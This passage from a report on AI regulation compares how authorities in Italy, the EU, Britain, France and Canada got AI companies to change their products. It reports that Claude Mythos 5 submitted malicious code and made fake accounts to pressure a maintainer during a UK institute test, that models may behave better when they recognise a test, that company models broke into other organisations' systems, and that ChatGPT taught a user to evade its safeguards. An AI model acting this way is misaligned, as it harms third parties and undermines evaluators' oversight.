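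The police could search X's Paris office, but having an office there didn't help them question the man they wanted to see. X has not announced any change to Grok in response to the French case. A search could also make a company more reluctant to keep staff or records in a country that might investigate it, which would be bad for a safety team based there.

### Canada and the warning OpenAI didn't pass on

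On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded several others in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The shooter had made threats on ChatGPT (Ali, *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). OpenAI had noticed the conversations and banned the account in June 2025, but did not tell the police.

The Wall Street Journal reported after the shooting that about a dozen OpenAI employees had discussed the account and that some had urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police. The leaders decided that the account didn't meet their standard of a credible and imminent threat. On the four-step scale of influence, those employees got no further than being heard.

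Canada had no law that required OpenAI to report the threats, but after eight people died, its AI minister summoned company representatives to Ottawa. Before the end of February, OpenAI promised to refer more cases to the police and to set up a direct contact for Canadian officers. It acknowledged that it would have reported the account under the new rules. Public anger and one meeting brought about changes that the company's own staff could not. The looser standard for referrals seems to apply outside Canada too.

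British Columbia sued OpenAI in California, the company's home state, on 21 September, asserting that a single telephone call to the police could have prevented the shooting, according to Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*. The province also alleges in the lawsuit that OpenAI never delivered the safety reforms it had promised, as Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports. If this is true, Canada achieved less than the February promises suggest.

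Getting information has been slow too. The attorney general told reporters that OpenAI had refused to give the provincial government the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reported that an American journalist obtained some of the conversations and found that ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its own safeguards. Safety testers look for this kind of weakness before a release. In October OpenAI asked a court in British Columbia to review the provincial privacy commissioner's order that it hand over documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

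### The EU AI Office's first requests

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, according to Mätzler. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 developers. Some concerned the safety of the most advanced models, and others concerned copyright and transparency.

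The EU AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems. The office had decided that the documents the companies offered voluntarily were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. In September, a Commission spokesman had told developers to "get their house in order", Cornelißen reported.

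By early December the Commission had not announced a fine, a restriction or a recall of any model under these powers. OpenAI brought in its first embedded outside assessors in November. This relates to one of Virkkunen's subjects, but no public evidence connects the two, and OpenAI had its own reasons to want outside assessors after the Hugging Face incident.

The office also depends on companies to tell it when something has gone wrong. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). An employee in London or Dublin who knew about the incident could have told the office weeks earlier, though an employee in London would have faced some legal risk.

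### A British test without legal powers

The UK AI Security Institute can't order a company to do anything, but in July 2026 it found that Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model did this while the institute was testing its hacking abilities, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. In its October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the institute said that no harm had resulted.

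The institute then replayed the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often, although it often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also described the scenario as a test more often, so some of the improvement may come from recognising the test.

Anthropic published its own assessment the same month and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", but there is no public sign that it delayed or withdrew a model because of the finding. It listened to the institute and agreed with the main point, which is the first step on the scale. The Garante got more from OpenAI in a day, but the institute had learned much more about how the model behaves than a data protection authority normally would. The institute's weak legal position may even help it get access,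 since a company might give less to a body that could fine it for what it found.

### The cases compared

| Case | Power used | What the company did | Time | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, March 2023 | Emergency data protection order | OpenAI blocked Italy, then returned with new controls | A day to block, four weeks to return | Italy and Europe, except for a worldwide history setting |
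| Bard, June 2023 | Informal objection | Google postponed its launch and added privacy controls | About a month | Delay in the EU only |
| Meta's AI training, June 2024 | Informal request | Meta paused training and held back its assistant | Over eleven months in the EU | The EU and, for about three months, Britain |
| Grok's training data, August 2024 | Urgent court application | X stopped using three months of posts | Days to suspend, four weeks to make it permanent | European users' posts |
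| Grok's images, Ofcom, January 2026 | Online Safety Act investigation | X limited image editing and generation, and later fixed age checks | Nine days from first contact, case still open | Editing limit worldwide, generation limit only where illegal |
| Grok's images, European Commission, January 2026 | Digital Services Act investigation | No separate change announced | Open after ten months | None so far |
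| Grok's images, France, February 2026 | Criminal investigation and office search | Musk missed his interview | Case still open | None so far |
| Tumbler Ridge, February 2026 | Ministerial pressure, then a lawsuit and a document order | OpenAI promised to refer more cases to police | About two weeks for the promise | Contact for Canada, referral standard apparently wider |
| AI Office, August 2026 | Formal information requests | No change announced in response | Open after three months | None so far |
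| Claude Mythos 5, July 2026 | None, voluntary testing | Anthropic published its own assessment | About three months | No known effect on a release |

The companies made most of their changes before any authority ruled that they had broken the law. An emergency order, a court date or bad publicity seems to have influenced them more than the prospect of a fine. This is mildly encouraging for a London researcher with a week before a launch, because it shows that a company can act within days. But in nearly all these cases the product was already on sale or the company had announced its plans, so the authorities knew what to object to.

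### One standard for the world, or one for each region?

This record can be read in two ways. Companies may change their products everywhere because a single standard is cheaper to run, which would let a strict regulator in one country protect people in all the others. Or they may delay or withhold a product in the strict region and leave it unchanged elsewhere.

OpenAI's history setting and X's limit on editing photographs support the first reading, and OpenAI's new standard for calling the police probably does too. The delays to Bard and Meta's assistant, Meta's withheld models, and X's limit on generating images support the second. The second reading fits the record better, especially where a change made the company lose users, data or time.

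Online companies have a simple reason to behave like this. A carmaker that builds two versions of an engine may need two production lines, but OpenAI could block access from a country in about a day. Suppose a company expects a new model to earn $100 million a week, a fifth of it in the EU. A four-week delay everywhere would postpone $400 million of sales, while the same delay in the EU alone would postpone $80 million. The company is better off with the regional delay unless running two release schedules costs more than $320 million.

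By contrast, a company would probably use a safeguard worldwide. Apart from computing, a filter that reads the six messages together would cost about as much to write and maintain for the EU alone as for everyone, and few paying customers would want help attacking hospitals. A change in training would usually reach everyone too. A regulator that wants to protect people outside its own country should therefore ask for a better safeguard or better training before it asks for a delay.

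The public record may exaggerate how often companies limit their response to the regulator's own region. Blocked access in one country makes the news, but a company that improves a model for all users to satisfy a regulator has no reason to announce it. Some of the authorities also asked only for local protection, so these cases can't show how a company would have responded to a broader request.

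### Did local safety staff make a difference?

None of the public accounts attributes any of these changes to a safety researcher in a satellite office. The staff they mention are mostly executives, spokespeople and lawyers. X had few safety staff who could have influenced the changes. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users.

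The best evidence of safety staff pushing for a different decision comes from OpenAI, where staff tried and failed before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. It is unclear from the reports which office they worked in. Anthropic's London researchers work in the same city as the AI Security Institute and may well have discussed the Mythos test with its staff, but neither organisation has credited the researchers with a part in the response.

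This silence is weak evidence that local staff had no effect. Regulators keep their files confidential, and a company that answers Ofcom or the AI Office doesn't say who wrote the answer. A London team could have a filter ready when a regulator contacts the company, and executives might choose it over a regional block because it already works. Outsiders would see only the company's announcement. The AI Office could find out more by asking developers to list every internal objection to a release, where the objector worked, and what the company did about it.
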